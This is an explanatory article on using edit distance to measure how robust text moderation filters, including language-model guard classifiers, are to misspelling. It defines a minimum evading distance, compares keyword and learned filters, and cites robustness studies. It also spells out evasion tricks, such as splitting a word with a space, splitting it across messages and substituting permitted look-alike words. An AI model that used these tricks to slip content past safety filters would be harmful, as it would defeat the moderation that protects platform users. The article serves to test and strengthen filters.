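# Edit distance as a measure of how robust text moderation filters are to misspelling

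## Edit distance, text filters and the smallest evading edit

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. Spelling checkers use it to guess which word a typist meant, and biologists use versions of it to compare DNA sequences. It can also measure how well a text moderation filter, a program that blocks unwanted messages, copes with misspelling. A filter that lets a blocked message through after one letter is changed is much less robust than one that requires at least ten changes.

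Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that contains the word "casino". It blocks "Visit our casino tonight" but allows "Visit our cazino tonight", which almost any reader will still understand. Changing one letter is enough to evade the filter, and the unchanged message is blocked, so the smallest evading edit for this message has an edit distance of 1.

Many filters are now far more elaborate than a list of words, but altered characters still cause errors. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text with altered characters, tested 12 language models as moderators and found that the alterations lowered their accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on average. The result does not depend on one weak model, since leaving out any single model keeps the average drop between 5.6 and 6.9 points. The average drop is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't measure how much a sender has to change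 to get a particular message through. Measuring that requires an exact way of counting changes.

### Counting edits

An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one character. The Levenshtein distance between two strings x and y, written d(x, y), is the smallest number of edits that turns x into y. Levenshtein (1965) introduced the measure in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* for error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message that a noisy channel has corrupted. NIST's dictionary of algorithms lists "edit distance" as another name for it (*Levenshtein distance*, 2019).

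The distance is zero only when the strings are identical, and it is the same in both directions because a deletion undoes an insertion. It is at least the difference between the two lengths and at most the length of the longer string. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that going through an intermediate string never takes fewer edits than the direct distance. This matters in testing because someone who alters a message step by step, and sometimes reverses an earlier change, may make eight edits and end up with a text only five edits from the original, in which case the tester should record five.

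Trying every sequence of edits would take far too long, and there is no need to, because the distance between two strings follows from the distances between their beginnings. Let D(i, j) stand for the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of y. When one of the beginnings is empty, the answer is immediate, since i deletions empty a string of i characters and j insertions build one of j:

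D(i, 0) = i  and  D(0, j) = j

Otherwise, consider the last character of each beginning. One option is to delete the last character of x, which costs 1 on top of D(i−1, j). Another is to insert the last character of y, which costs 1 on top of D(i, j−1). The remaining option is to pair the two characters with each other, which is free if they are equal and costs one substitution if they differ. The distance is the cheapest of these:

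D(i, j) = min { 1 + D(i−1, j),  1 + D(i, j−1),  c + D(i−1, j−1) }

where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they do not. Each value depends only on its neighbours above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left, so a program can fill in a table row by row and read the answer from the bottom right corner. Computer scientists know this way of building a large answer from stored smaller ones as dynamic programming. Here is the table for "casino" (down the side) and "cosine" (along the top):

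| | | c | o | s | i | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| a | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| i | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| n | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| o | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **2** |

The distance from "casino" to "cosine" is 2. Tracing the bold cells back from the corner recovers the edits, which are both substitutions. From start to end, the value rises from 0 to 1 where "o" replaces "a" and from 1 to 2 where "e" replaces "o", and it stays the same where the letters match.

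Navarro notes in *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching* that researchers in different fields rediscovered this procedure many times. Its running time grows with the product of the two messages' lengths. Two messages of 200 characters need a table of about 40,000 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly. Often a tester only wants to know whether the distance exceeds an edit budget k, the largest number of edits the test allows the attacker. The program can then skip most of the table, because a cell more than k places off the main diagonal compares beginnings of the two messages whose lengths differ by more than k, so its value must also exceed k.

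### Related distances, and what counts as a character

Several other measures have names similar to edit distance but can give different results. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, so it allows only substitutions. It suits a channel that corrupts characters without losing any. It is a poor fit for misspellings because one missing letter shifts every letter after it. For example, "stone" and "tones" differ in all five positions, even though deleting the first "s" of "stone" and adding one at the end gives "tones".

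The Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth operation, the swap of two adjacent characters, which counts as one edit. Under the plain Levenshtein distance a swap counts as two. *Addendum to Lecture 3* (Teufel, 2014) gives the example of "cat" and "act". To handle swaps, the table method adds D(i−2, j−2) + 1 as an option for D(i, j) when the last two characters of one beginning are the last two of the other in reverse order. This common shortcut does not allow further edits inside a swapped pair, so it gives a distance of 3 between "ca" and "abc", although a swap followed by an insertion would turn one into the other in two edits.

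Some coding theorists leave substitutions out of the definition. *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) defines the Levenshtein distance by deletions and insertions alone, so replacing a letter counts as two edits. Anyone who borrows a formula or software should check which definition it uses.

| Pair | Levenshtein | Hamming | Damerau–Levenshtein | Insertions and deletions only |
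|---|---|---|---|---|
| casino, cosine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| stone, tones | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| cat, act | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| cat, cart | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

Navarro, citing work from the 1960s, reports that allowing a single insertion, deletion, replacement or swap is enough to correct 80% of misspelled words. Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits, so a test with a budget of 1 leaves out swaps, which are among the most common typing errors. Raising the budget to 2 includes them, along with many stranger alterations.

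Edit distance also depends on what counts as a character. "CASINO" is six substitutions away from "casino" if capitals count as separate characters and zero if they do not. Putting spaces between adjacent letters takes five insertions, or none if the tester removes spaces before comparing. Both conventions are defensible. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, for example, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) convert upper case to lower case before classifying the text, so a change of capitals does not count as an edit in their experiments.

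For accented letters and non-Latin scripts, edit distance can depend on which units are compared. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number called a code point to each character, can represent "é" either as one code point or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions look the same on screen, but the distance between them is 2 in code points. In bytes of UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, it is 3, because the versions take up two and three bytes and have none in common. The programming language PHP has an older edit distance function that compares bytes and a newer one, *grapheme_levenshtein*, that compares grapheme clusters, which roughly correspond to what a reader sees as single characters. In the proposal for the newer function, *Grapheme cluster for levenshtein, grapheme_levenshtein function*, the two versions of "é" are at distance 0.

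Two teams can test the same filter with the same messages and publish different edit distances because they count edits differently. One team might count changing "casino" to "CASINO" as six edits and the other as none, though a filter that ignores capitals will block it either way. Readers can't tell why the distances differ unless both teams state their conventions.

### Filters and their two kinds of error

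A keyword filter blocks text that contains a listed word or phrase. The casino filter is a keyword filter with only one entry on its list. A learned filter is a classifier that its developers train on examples of wanted and unwanted text. It assigns each new message a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. Guard models are language models trained to classify another model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. They do the same job as other learned filters but encode much more information about language.

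Either kind of filter can fail in two ways, by allowing what it should block or by blocking what it should allow. Suppose 1,000 unwanted and 10,000 harmless messages arrive, and the filter blocks 900 of the unwanted and 200 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of unwanted messages that it blocks, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it blocks, is 2%. Harmless messages are usually the large majority, so even a low false positive rate can account for many of the blocked messages, nearly one in five in this example. Lowering a learned filter's threshold usually raises both rates and never lowers either, so the developer has to weigh blocking more unwanted messages against blocking more harmless ones.

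Published results often call the true positive rate recall, and report specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents learned safety filters for Polish, reports both on a test set that its developers altered with 15 techniques, including changes to diacritics, capitals, characters and spacing. Pooled across categories, the best of four versions caught about 69% of what it should have caught (recall 0.686) and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the rest (specificity 0.966).

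Such figures measure how well a filter handles alterations prepared in advance, and for accidental misspellings they may be all a developer needs. But a person trying to get a message past the filter can try one alteration after another and needs only one to work. Robustness against that person depends on the nearest alteration that succeeds, even if thousands of others at the same distance fail.

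### The minimum evading distance

Write F for the filter and take a message x that F blocks. The minimum evading distance of x is the smallest number of edits that leads to a text which the filter allows and which still has the meaning of x:

E(x) = min { d(x, x′) : F allows x′, and x′ keeps the meaning of x }

If no such text exists, E(x) is infinite. For a blocked message, it is at least 1. E(x) depends on both the filter and the message. Against the casino filter, a message that mentions the casino once has a minimum evading distance of 1, and a message that mentions it twice needs at least two edits, one for each mention. To describe a filter as a whole, a tester measures E(x) for many blocked messages and reports the distribution, for example as the share of messages with E(x) no greater than k.

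Without the condition about meaning, the distance would not measure evasion. Consider a perfect filter, one that blocks every invitation to gamble and allows everything else. It blocks "Visit our casino tonight" and correctly allows "Visit our cousin tonight", which is only three edits away. Without the condition, the filter's distance for this message would be at most 3, and testers would record a weakness that doesn't exist. With the condition, no evading text exists, so the distance is infinite. The condition does require a person or another model to judge meaning, whereas a program can compute everything else in the definition.

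Even a few edits can change a text's meaning. One substitution turns "The casino is now open" into "The casino is not open", and another turns "casino" into "casing". A short word can be turned into many others with one edit, and two edits in a six-letter word alter a third of it.

The definition covers only changes from "blocked" to "allowed". A misspelling can also get a harmless message blocked, as when a cook mistypes "casing" as "casino" and the message is caught by a filter for casino spam. Such errors may be serious, but they are false positives and should be counted in the false positive rate. Research on text classifiers often treats all label changes alike, so anyone applying its results to a filter has to separate out the results for messages that the filter originally blocked.

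Another reason to report the false positive rate with the distance is that a larger distance is an improvement only to the extent that harmless messages still get through. A filter that blocks every message has an infinite minimum evading distance for all of them, and it is useless. Developers can easily produce a less extreme version of this by accident. Lowering the threshold of a learned filter shrinks the set of texts it allows, so the minimum evading distance for each message it already blocked stays the same or goes up, even though the filter has learned nothing new about misspelling.

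### Trying everything, searching and proving

For a very short text, a tester could find the minimum evading distance by trying every string nearby. Using only the 26 lower-case letters, there are 333 strings within one edit of "casino", including the word itself. Deleting a letter gives 6 strings, and substituting one of the 25 other letters at each position gives 6 × 25 = 150. Inserting any of 26 letters in any of 7 places gives 7 × 26 = 182 results, of which 176 are distinct. The 6 duplicates arise because inserting a copy of a letter just before or just after the original gives the same string, as with a second "c" in "ccasino".

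Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, give general formulas that confirm two of these figures. For a string of n characters over an alphabet of q characters, one insertion yields 1 + (n+1)(q−1) different strings, and at most one substitution yields 1 + n(q−1), counting the original. With n = 6 and q = 26, these come to 176 and 151 for any word. The number of different strings produced by one deletion varies by word, because deleting either of two identical adjacent letters gives the same string. "Coffee" has only 4 distinct deletions, so it has 331 strings within one edit.

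A program can run 333 strings through a filter in very little time, but the number of strings grows fast as more edits are allowed. By the same formulas, two insertions into "casino" produce 17,701 strings, at most two substitutions produce 9,526, and one insertion combined with at most one substitution produces at least 13,301. These groups do not overlap, since their strings have eight, six and seven letters respectively. More than 40,000 strings are therefore within two edits of a six-letter word, even before counting those that involve a deletion.

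A whole message has more possible edits than a single word, because each extra character is another place for an edit and real text uses more than 26 symbols. Abad Rocamora and colleagues worked with two standard collections of short texts, sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and news items (AG-News). The largest number of strings within one edit of a single text was 33,742 in SST-2 and 85,686 in AG-News. They could check all of these strings at one edit, but at two edits the exhaustive check ran out of time on every collection they used.

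Beyond one or two edits, testers normally have to work with upper and lower bounds on E(x). To find an upper bound, a program searches through edits that look promising. If it finds a text x′ that the filter allows and that keeps the meaning of x, then E(x) is at most d(x, x′), regardless of how the program found x′. If the program finds nothing, this establishes very little, because there may be no evading text within the budget or the program may have missed one.

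A proof gives a lower bound on E(x), the minimum evading distance. If an analysis of how the filter computes its scores proves that every text within k edits of x remains blocked, then E(x) is at least k + 1. For example, if a search finds an evading text at distance 4 and a proof covers all texts within distance 1, E(x) is 2, 3 or 4. If the search finds an evading text at distance k + 1, E(x) is exactly k + 1.

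A search result counts as an upper bound only after someone has checked that the altered text still means what the original did. A proof that the filter catches every string within k edits needs no such check, because those strings include all the ones that keep the meaning. But the proof may be impossible for reasons of no practical interest, for instance because one edit turns the message into a harmless one that the filter is right to allow.

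Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare exhaustive checking, search and proof. Their classifiers sort text by categories such as topic and sentiment, so the experiment tests for changes of label in general, without checking meaning. They report robust accuracy at k, the share of test texts for which the correct class scores higher than every other class on every text within k edits. Search can miss a damaging edit, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while proof gives a lower bound.

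Their most accurate AG-News classifier got 74.80% of unaltered texts right. With one edit allowed, its robust accuracy was 62.20% according to search and 62.07% according to exhaustive checking, so the search missed only about one text in a thousand. The proof method guaranteed only 38.80%, and most of the drop from 74.80% reflects the weakness of the proof, not of the classifier. With two edits allowed, there was no exhaustive check. Search gave 46.47% and proof gave 13.93%, so for almost a third of the texts the researchers neither found two edits that break the classification nor proved that none exist. The gap between search and proof can be much smaller. On a collection of real and fake news articles, one of their classifiers had a robust accuracy at two edits of between 75.33% and 79.33%, though the researchers used only 50 test texts because the exhaustive check took so long.

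## Keyword filters and the cost of tolerating misspellings

A keyword filter's minimum evading distance is easy to work out because the filter has no scores or training data. If the filter looks for exact matches, the distance is normally one edit per listed word in the message. A single edit can turn "casino" into 332 other strings, 280 of which no longer contain the word. The other 52 add a letter at the front or the end, as in "casinos", and a filter that compares whole words also misses them.

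Evading the filter sometimes takes more or fewer than one edit per match. An edit can turn one listed word into another, and then the filter still blocks the message. If two listed phrases overlap, such as "casino" and "casino bonus", one edit inside "casino" removes both matches.

Exact matching misses ordinary inflected forms as well as misspellings, so a filter can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. Chernyak (2017), in *Comparison of String Similarity Measures for Obscenity Filtering*, tested a list of about 4,000 obscene Russian words on 60,868 different words from poems, novels, song lyrics and social media. Annotators had marked 1,261 of these as obscene, and exact matching found only 14% of them. Because Russian words take many endings, comparing stems instead of whole words raised the share to 40%.

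Keeping the keyword list short and having the filter catch near matches is more practical than listing every misspelling. Covering two edits to "casino" alone would take more than 40,000 entries.

### Searching for near matches

An approximate filter with tolerance t blocks a message if any stretch of its text is within t edits of a listed word. Comparing the word with every possible stretch separately would repeat a great deal of work. Navarro credits Sellers with turning the edit distance table into a search method in 1980. The only change is in the top row, which now contains zeros:

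D(0, j) = 0 for every j

The zeros mean that a match can begin anywhere in the text at no cost. The program fills in the other cells by the same rule as before. Each cell in the bottom row then holds the smallest distance between the listed word and any stretch of text that ends at that character. Here is the search for "casino" in the text "a cazino", with ␣ for the space:

| | | a | ␣ | c | a | z | i | n | o |
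|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| i | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| n | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| o | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** |

The bottom row falls to 1 at the last letter, so a filter with tolerance 1 blocks this text.

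For a word of m letters and a message of n characters, the program fills about m × n cells and only has to keep one column in memory at a time. Searching a 200-character message for "casino" means filling 1,200 cells, and searching it for 1,000 six-letter words means filling 1.2 million. That is quick for one message, but a platform with a billion such messages a day would have to fill more than 10¹⁵ cells a day. Navarro also describes faster methods whose worst-case running time grows with t × n.

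Another approach is to build a Levenshtein automaton for each listed word in advance. This is a kind of finite automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. It accepts exactly the strings that are within a given tolerance of the word. In its simplest form, each state records how many letters of the word the automaton has accounted for and how many edits it has used. For "casino" with tolerance 1, there are 7 possible letter counts (0 to 6) and 2 possible edit counts (0 or 1), which gives 14 states. When the next character is the expected letter, the automaton can move one letter forward without using an edit. It can also use an edit to treat the character as a substitute for the expected letter, ignore it as an extra letter, or skip a letter of the word that is missing from the text.

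Because several of these moves may be possible at once, a program has to track several states. A deterministic automaton avoids this by combining each possible set of states into a single state, so every character leads to exactly one move. Schulz and Mihov, in *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata*, show that for any fixed tolerance a program can build the deterministic automaton in time proportional to the length of the word. The filter does this once per listed word and reuses the result for every message. To search running text instead of single words, the program keeps the starting state active at every character, which has the same effect as the row of zeros. Both methods block the same messages, so the choice affects only speed and memory.

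### At least t + 1 edits per occurrence

Suppose a filter uses approximate matching over raw text, and a message x contains r non-overlapping occurrences of listed words, each longer than t characters. Then every text x′ that the filter allows is at least r(t + 1) edits away from x.

This holds because a smallest set of edits that turns x into x′ must include at least t + 1 edits to each occurrence of a listed word. The edits to an occurrence of a word w turn it into some stretch u of x′. If there were t or fewer of them, u would be within t edits of w and the filter would block x′. (If u is empty, the edits have deleted every letter of w, which also takes more than t edits.) No edit counts towards two occurrences, because they share no characters, and an insertion exactly between two adjacent occurrences can be assigned to either one. The total is therefore at least r(t + 1).

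To evade a filter with tolerance t = 2, a message that mentions a casino twice needs at least six edits, three per mention. This is a lower bound on the minimum evading distance because it holds however the edits are made. The bound is often exact, because t + 1 substitutions in each occurrence are normally enough to get past the filter, provided that readers can still make out the word. If the original message contains a misspelling s edits from the listed word, the triangle inequality guarantees only t + 1 − s edits for that occurrence.

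Some processing before the search doesn't affect the guarantee. For example, if the filter converts letters to lower case one by one, an edit to the raw text still changes at most one character of the converted text.

If a filter splits text into words at spaces and compares whole words, one edit can defeat it even when a tolerance of 2 should require three. Inserting a space turns "casino" into "cas ino", and the filter allows both pieces because each is three edits from "casino". Deleting a space can do the same, because "ourcasino" is also three edits from "casino". A search over the raw text treats a space like any other character, so it finds "cas ino" at distance 1 and the "casino" inside "ourcasino" at distance 0.

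### Harmless text within the tolerance

Tolerating misspellings can also make a filter block ordinary words. "Casing" is one edit from "casino", so a filter for "casino" with tolerance 1 blocks it. Tolerance 2 adds "cosine", "casein" and "basin", along with more common words such as "cabin" and "caring".

Searching raw text makes this worse, because the match can lie inside a longer word or run across a space. As a whole word, "occasion" is four edits from "casino". But it contains "casio", which is one insertion away from "casino", so a raw search with tolerance 1 blocks every message containing the word "occasion". It also blocks "Lucas now", because replacing the space in "cas no" with an "i" gives "casino".

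| Tolerance for "casino" | Also blocked when comparing whole words | Further text blocked when searching raw text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | casing, camino | occasion, Lucas now |
| 2 | cosine, casein, basin, cabin, caring | increasing, purchasing, America since |
| 3 | cousin, using, raisin | business, since |

A developer therefore has to choose between a filter that one space can defeat and a filter that blocks "occasion".

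Tolerating misspellings causes the most false matches for short words. If a listed word has m letters, a raw search with tolerance t blocks any text that contains m − t consecutive letters of it, because t insertions can supply the rest. With tolerance 1, that means five consecutive letters for "casino" but only two for "bet", so the filter blocks any text containing "be" or "et", including "number" and "letter". Comparing whole words helps only a little, because "bet" is one edit away from "be", "but", "get", "let", "set" and about twenty other English words. Longer words have fewer close matches, and almost no English word except "roulettes" is within one edit of the eight-letter "roulette". But at tolerance 2, a raw search for "roulette" blocks "your letter", because it contains "r lette", which is two edits away.

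Navarro gives a more general account of the same effect, based on the ratio of the tolerance to the word's length. In random text, as long as this ratio stays below a critical level, the chance of an accidental match at each position shrinks exponentially as the word gets longer. Above that level, almost every position matches. In Navarro's experiments with very long patterns, the critical ratio was close to 1 − 1.09/√σ for an alphabet of σ equally likely characters, or about 0.81 for 32 characters. A tolerance of 2 for a six-letter word gives a ratio of only 0.33, but the chance of an accidental match can still be large for words of three or six letters, and English is far from random. Many of the false matches for "casino" arise because so many English words end in "-ing".

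### Reducing the false positives

One remedy is to tolerate more edits in longer words. A filter might require exact matches for words of up to four letters, allow one edit for five to eight letters, and allow two for longer words. Evading the filter then takes at least one, two or three edits per occurrence, respectively. This removes the worst false positives, but it leaves short words as easy to disguise as under exact matching.

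Another remedy is a list of permitted words, such as "casing" and "cabin", that the filter ignores even when they are close to a listed word. This doesn't protect people who misspell the permitted words. If someone types "casin" for "casing", the result is in no dictionary and is one edit from "casino". Navarro cites typing error rates of 1% to 3.2% and spelling error rates of 1.5% to 2.5%, so this will happen regularly on a busy platform. The list can also be used to evade the filter. "Visit our casing tonight" is one edit from the original, and if readers guess what it means, the minimum evading distance is back to 1, however high the tolerance.

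The filter can also take the surrounding words into account, and filters that do this are usually learned. Sood, Antin and Churchill, in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, tried all three remedies on comments posted to a social news site in 2010. Crowd workers labelled 6,354 comments and found profanity in 9.4% of them. The researchers started with a public list of swear words and added an edit distance check for words that were not on it. A pilot run flagged many ordinary words and first names, so they exempted any word in an English dictionary or a list of names. They set the threshold by word length, with a separate rule for words containing punctuation. They also trained a classifier on word stems and pairs of adjacent words.

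The table gives their results. Precision is the share of blocked comments that contained profanity. The false positive rates are estimates calculated from precision, recall and the 9.4% share, all of which are rounded.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, exact matches | 0.56 | 0.37 | 3.0% |
| Word list or edit distance | 0.55 | 0.42 | 3.6% |
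| Classifier alone | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.8% |
| Classifier, word list or edit distance | 0.62 | 0.64 | 4.1% |
| Classifier, confirmed by word list or edit distance | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.2% |

Adding edit distance to the list caught roughly 30 more profane comments but also blocked roughly 30 more clean ones. That increase in false positives is moderate, but it was measured with the exemptions in place. The filter also has no t + 1 guarantee, because it compares whole words. Exact matching already produced most of the false positives, in comments that contained a listed word but that the workers did not consider profane. The classifier reached the same recall as the list with edit distance while blocking far fewer clean comments. Blocking only the comments that both methods flagged nearly eliminated false positives but missed four out of five profane comments.

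Chernyak tested a filter that tolerated far too many edits. When it allowed up to four or up to seven, it found more than 90% of the obscene Russian words, but only about 2% of the words it flagged were obscene. These figures imply that it flagged at least four-fifths of the harmless words in the collection. Chernyak concludes that edit distance is too general for this task, but the experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It did not test tolerances of one or two edits, and seven edits can turn any word of up to seven letters into any other such word.

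### How people alter words in practice

How much tolerance a filter needs depends on what people write. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied the chat in Roblox, an online gaming platform with many users under 18. Roblox provides no interface for collecting messages, so they recorded the screen in four popular games, in both the 9+ and 13+ age settings, and extracted the chat with text recognition software. They obtained 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had replaced at least part of about 88,000 of these messages (4.3%) with hash signs.

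The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked repeatedly, to find out how people get around the masking. They stopped when further reading turned up no new techniques. They describe six: splitting text over several messages (the most frequent), rewording, altered spelling, code words, replacing letters with digits or symbols, and trying out variants to see what gets through. The analysis is qualitative and gives no percentage for altered spelling. Even exact counts would not describe Roblox users in general, because the team picked users with many masked messages.

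Tolerating misspellings doesn't help against a word split across messages if the filter checks each message separately, because no single message contains the whole word. A filter could join a user's recent messages and search them as one text. A break in the middle of a word would then count as one inserted character, as a space does, and the t + 1 guarantee would apply to the joined text. But the earlier pieces would already be on other players' screens, so the filter could block only the last one.

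Kaushik and Hasan recommend using approximate string matching with regularly updated lists to catch altered spellings, and reserving slower language models for serious cases such as grooming. They did not test this combination or measure how many harmless messages it would block. That number could be large on a platform where many users are still learning to spell.

Le, Lee and colleagues compiled a much larger collection of spellings in *Perturbations in the Wild*, extracting more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18.3 million texts, including social media posts, news comments and search queries. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike, using a code that also recognises look-alike characters, and then keeps those within a chosen Levenshtein distance of each other. They use closeness in sound and spelling as a rough substitute for closeness in meaning.

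People often put capitals in the middle of words, insert hyphens, repeat letters, replace letters with emoticons or swap in letters that sound similar. These changes differ greatly in how many edits they add. Capitals add none if the filter ignores case, and a single hyphen adds one. Repeated letters can add any number. A word with five extra copies of one letter is five edits from the original but still readable, which is why Le and colleagues consider fixed edit thresholds inadequate. A filter can reduce each run of a repeated letter to a single letter before comparing, but then "coop" and "cop" become identical.

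Software that invents misspellings tends to produce different ones from those people write. Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, an attack program that imitates typing errors, on a list of more than 3,000 offensive words. In 34 million news comments, 7% of TextBugger's variants appeared, compared with 56% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO had an advantage because news comments were among its sources, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a test built only on invented typos would miss many of the misspellings people write.

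Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO's spellings to build the *NoisyHate* benchmark. They took toxic comments from a public dataset, altered one important word in each, and asked crowd workers whether the result was a believable substitute for the original. Of 2,120 sentences, 1,339 passed. The workers rejected more than 30% of the alterations that removed letters or used special characters, but only 11% of those that used capitals to pick out a second word inside the first. Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, classified 81.4% of the original sentences as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones. These are true positive rates, because every sentence in the benchmark is toxic, so the benchmark cannot measure false positives.

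A tolerance of 2 is probably enough for most accidental misspellings, including swaps, judging by the 80% figure that Navarro cites. Neither ANTHRO nor NoisyHate includes a published distribution of edit counts for deliberate misspellings, and one drawn from ANTHRO would be biased because its search discards anything beyond the chosen distance. Ye and colleagues tested a spelling corrector that looks for known words within a fixed Levenshtein distance, and it restored only 54% of the words with repeated letters and 48% of those with missing letters. In some failures the intended word may have been out of range, and in others the corrector may have selected a different word nearby. A developer who wants to set the tolerance from evidence can collect altered words from the platform's own blocked and reported messages, pair them with the intended words, and count the edits.

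## How learned filters react to misspelled text

The number of edits a learned filter withstands depends on what it learned in training, not on a tolerance setting, and varies from one message to the next. For example, the filter may allow "Visit our cazino tonight" but block a longer advertisement with the same typo.

### From letters to tokens

Most recent learned filters are built on language models, which usually process text as tokens rather than individual letters. A program called a tokeniser produces these tokens by keeping common words whole and splitting rarer words into several pieces, called subwords.

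Byte-pair encoding is a widely used way to build the list of tokens. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that is most frequent in a large collection of text. Suppose it has learned these merges, in this order:

1. c + a → ca
2. i + n → in
3. s + in → sin
4. ca + sin → casin
5. casin + o → casino

The merges turn "casino" into a single token. Only the first two apply to "cazino", leaving the four tokens "ca", "z", "in" and "o". Substituting one letter has replaced a familiar token with four fragments that occur in many unrelated words. Real tokenisers have much longer lists of merges and may split "cazino" differently.

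A typo can also produce a token that the model has hardly ever seen. In this example, "casin" is on the list only as a step towards "casino". It almost never occurs alone in ordinary text, but leaving off the final "o" produces it. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of adding a third "s" to "assembly", which turns one token into two, including the rare "sembly". Removing such leftover tokens made models better at correcting misspelled words and at answering questions containing misspellings.

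Missing spaces have a similar effect. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") written without its space. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so the token "ns" joins the end of one word to the start of the next.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. The later layers work from these embeddings, not from the letters. Researchers often compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), splitting "assignment" into "assign" and "ment" gave a cosine similarity of only 0.21, even though the spelling was correct.

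Unusual splits explain only part of the problem, because some models handle them well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on correctly spelled text cut into single characters. Models that had only learned to predict text produced incoherent output, while versions with further training on instructions coped much better. A typo can also disturb a model considerably without changing the split, for example by replacing one token with another.

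### Context and the margin

In each later layer, the model updates its representation of every token using information from other tokens, which can repair some of the damage caused by a misspelling. For example, "Visit our ... tonight" suggests a venue, and "jackpot" or "free spins" elsewhere in the message would narrow down what kind. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified parts of language models that help make these repairs. Neurons in the early and late layers make repairs using nearby text, and either group can do so without the other. Neurons in the middle layers make most of the repairs that depend on the wider context.

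The last layer produces a score for each label. The margin is the gap between the score for the chosen label and the score for the best alternative. With two labels, "block" and "allow", let m be the first score minus the second. The usual conversion to a probability of "block" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A threshold of 0.5 on p therefore means choosing the label with the higher score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses this rule for a guard model that covers Russian and English.

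Suppose that misspelling "casino" lowers m by 2.5 in an imaginary filter. The result depends on how much other evidence the message contains:

| Message | m before | m after | p after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit our casino tonight | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | allow |
| Visit our casino tonight for free spins and a jackpot bonus | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.83 | block |

In a real model, the longer message would probably also reduce the drop itself, because the extra words help the model recognise the misspelled word.

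Accuracy on clean text depends only on which side of the threshold each message falls, so it doesn't measure how far messages are from the threshold. Two equally accurate filters can therefore handle typos very differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 language models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 percentage points when the requests contained random typos. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 1.3 points, and a DeepSeek model of similar size lost 25.9. These differences are large, but smaller ones between models mean little because the test used 500 requests and one random set of typos.

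### Reading characters instead of subwords

A model that reads single characters or bytes avoids fragmentation. It receives "cazino" as "casino" with one of six symbols changed. So far, tests have found that such models have only a small and uneven advantage in handling typos.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. One used the tokeniser of ByT5, which reads bytes. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions and on versions that native speakers had altered, and reported the relative loss of accuracy:

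(accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals

| Alteration | Byte-level model | Average of all 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| English noise (typos, spacing, scanning errors, look-alike characters) | 14% | 15% |
| The same kinds of noise in four other languages | 18% | 21% |
| English spelling and grammar errors | 4% | 11% |

The byte-level model did clearly better on spelling and grammar errors but was close to average on English noise. The model that lost least to English noise, at 10%, used TokenMonster, a subword tokeniser that limits the number of ways the same word can be split. Reading bytes also splits each text into many more tokens. All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser on 471. These were general language models answering quiz questions,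 so the results are only indirect evidence about filters.

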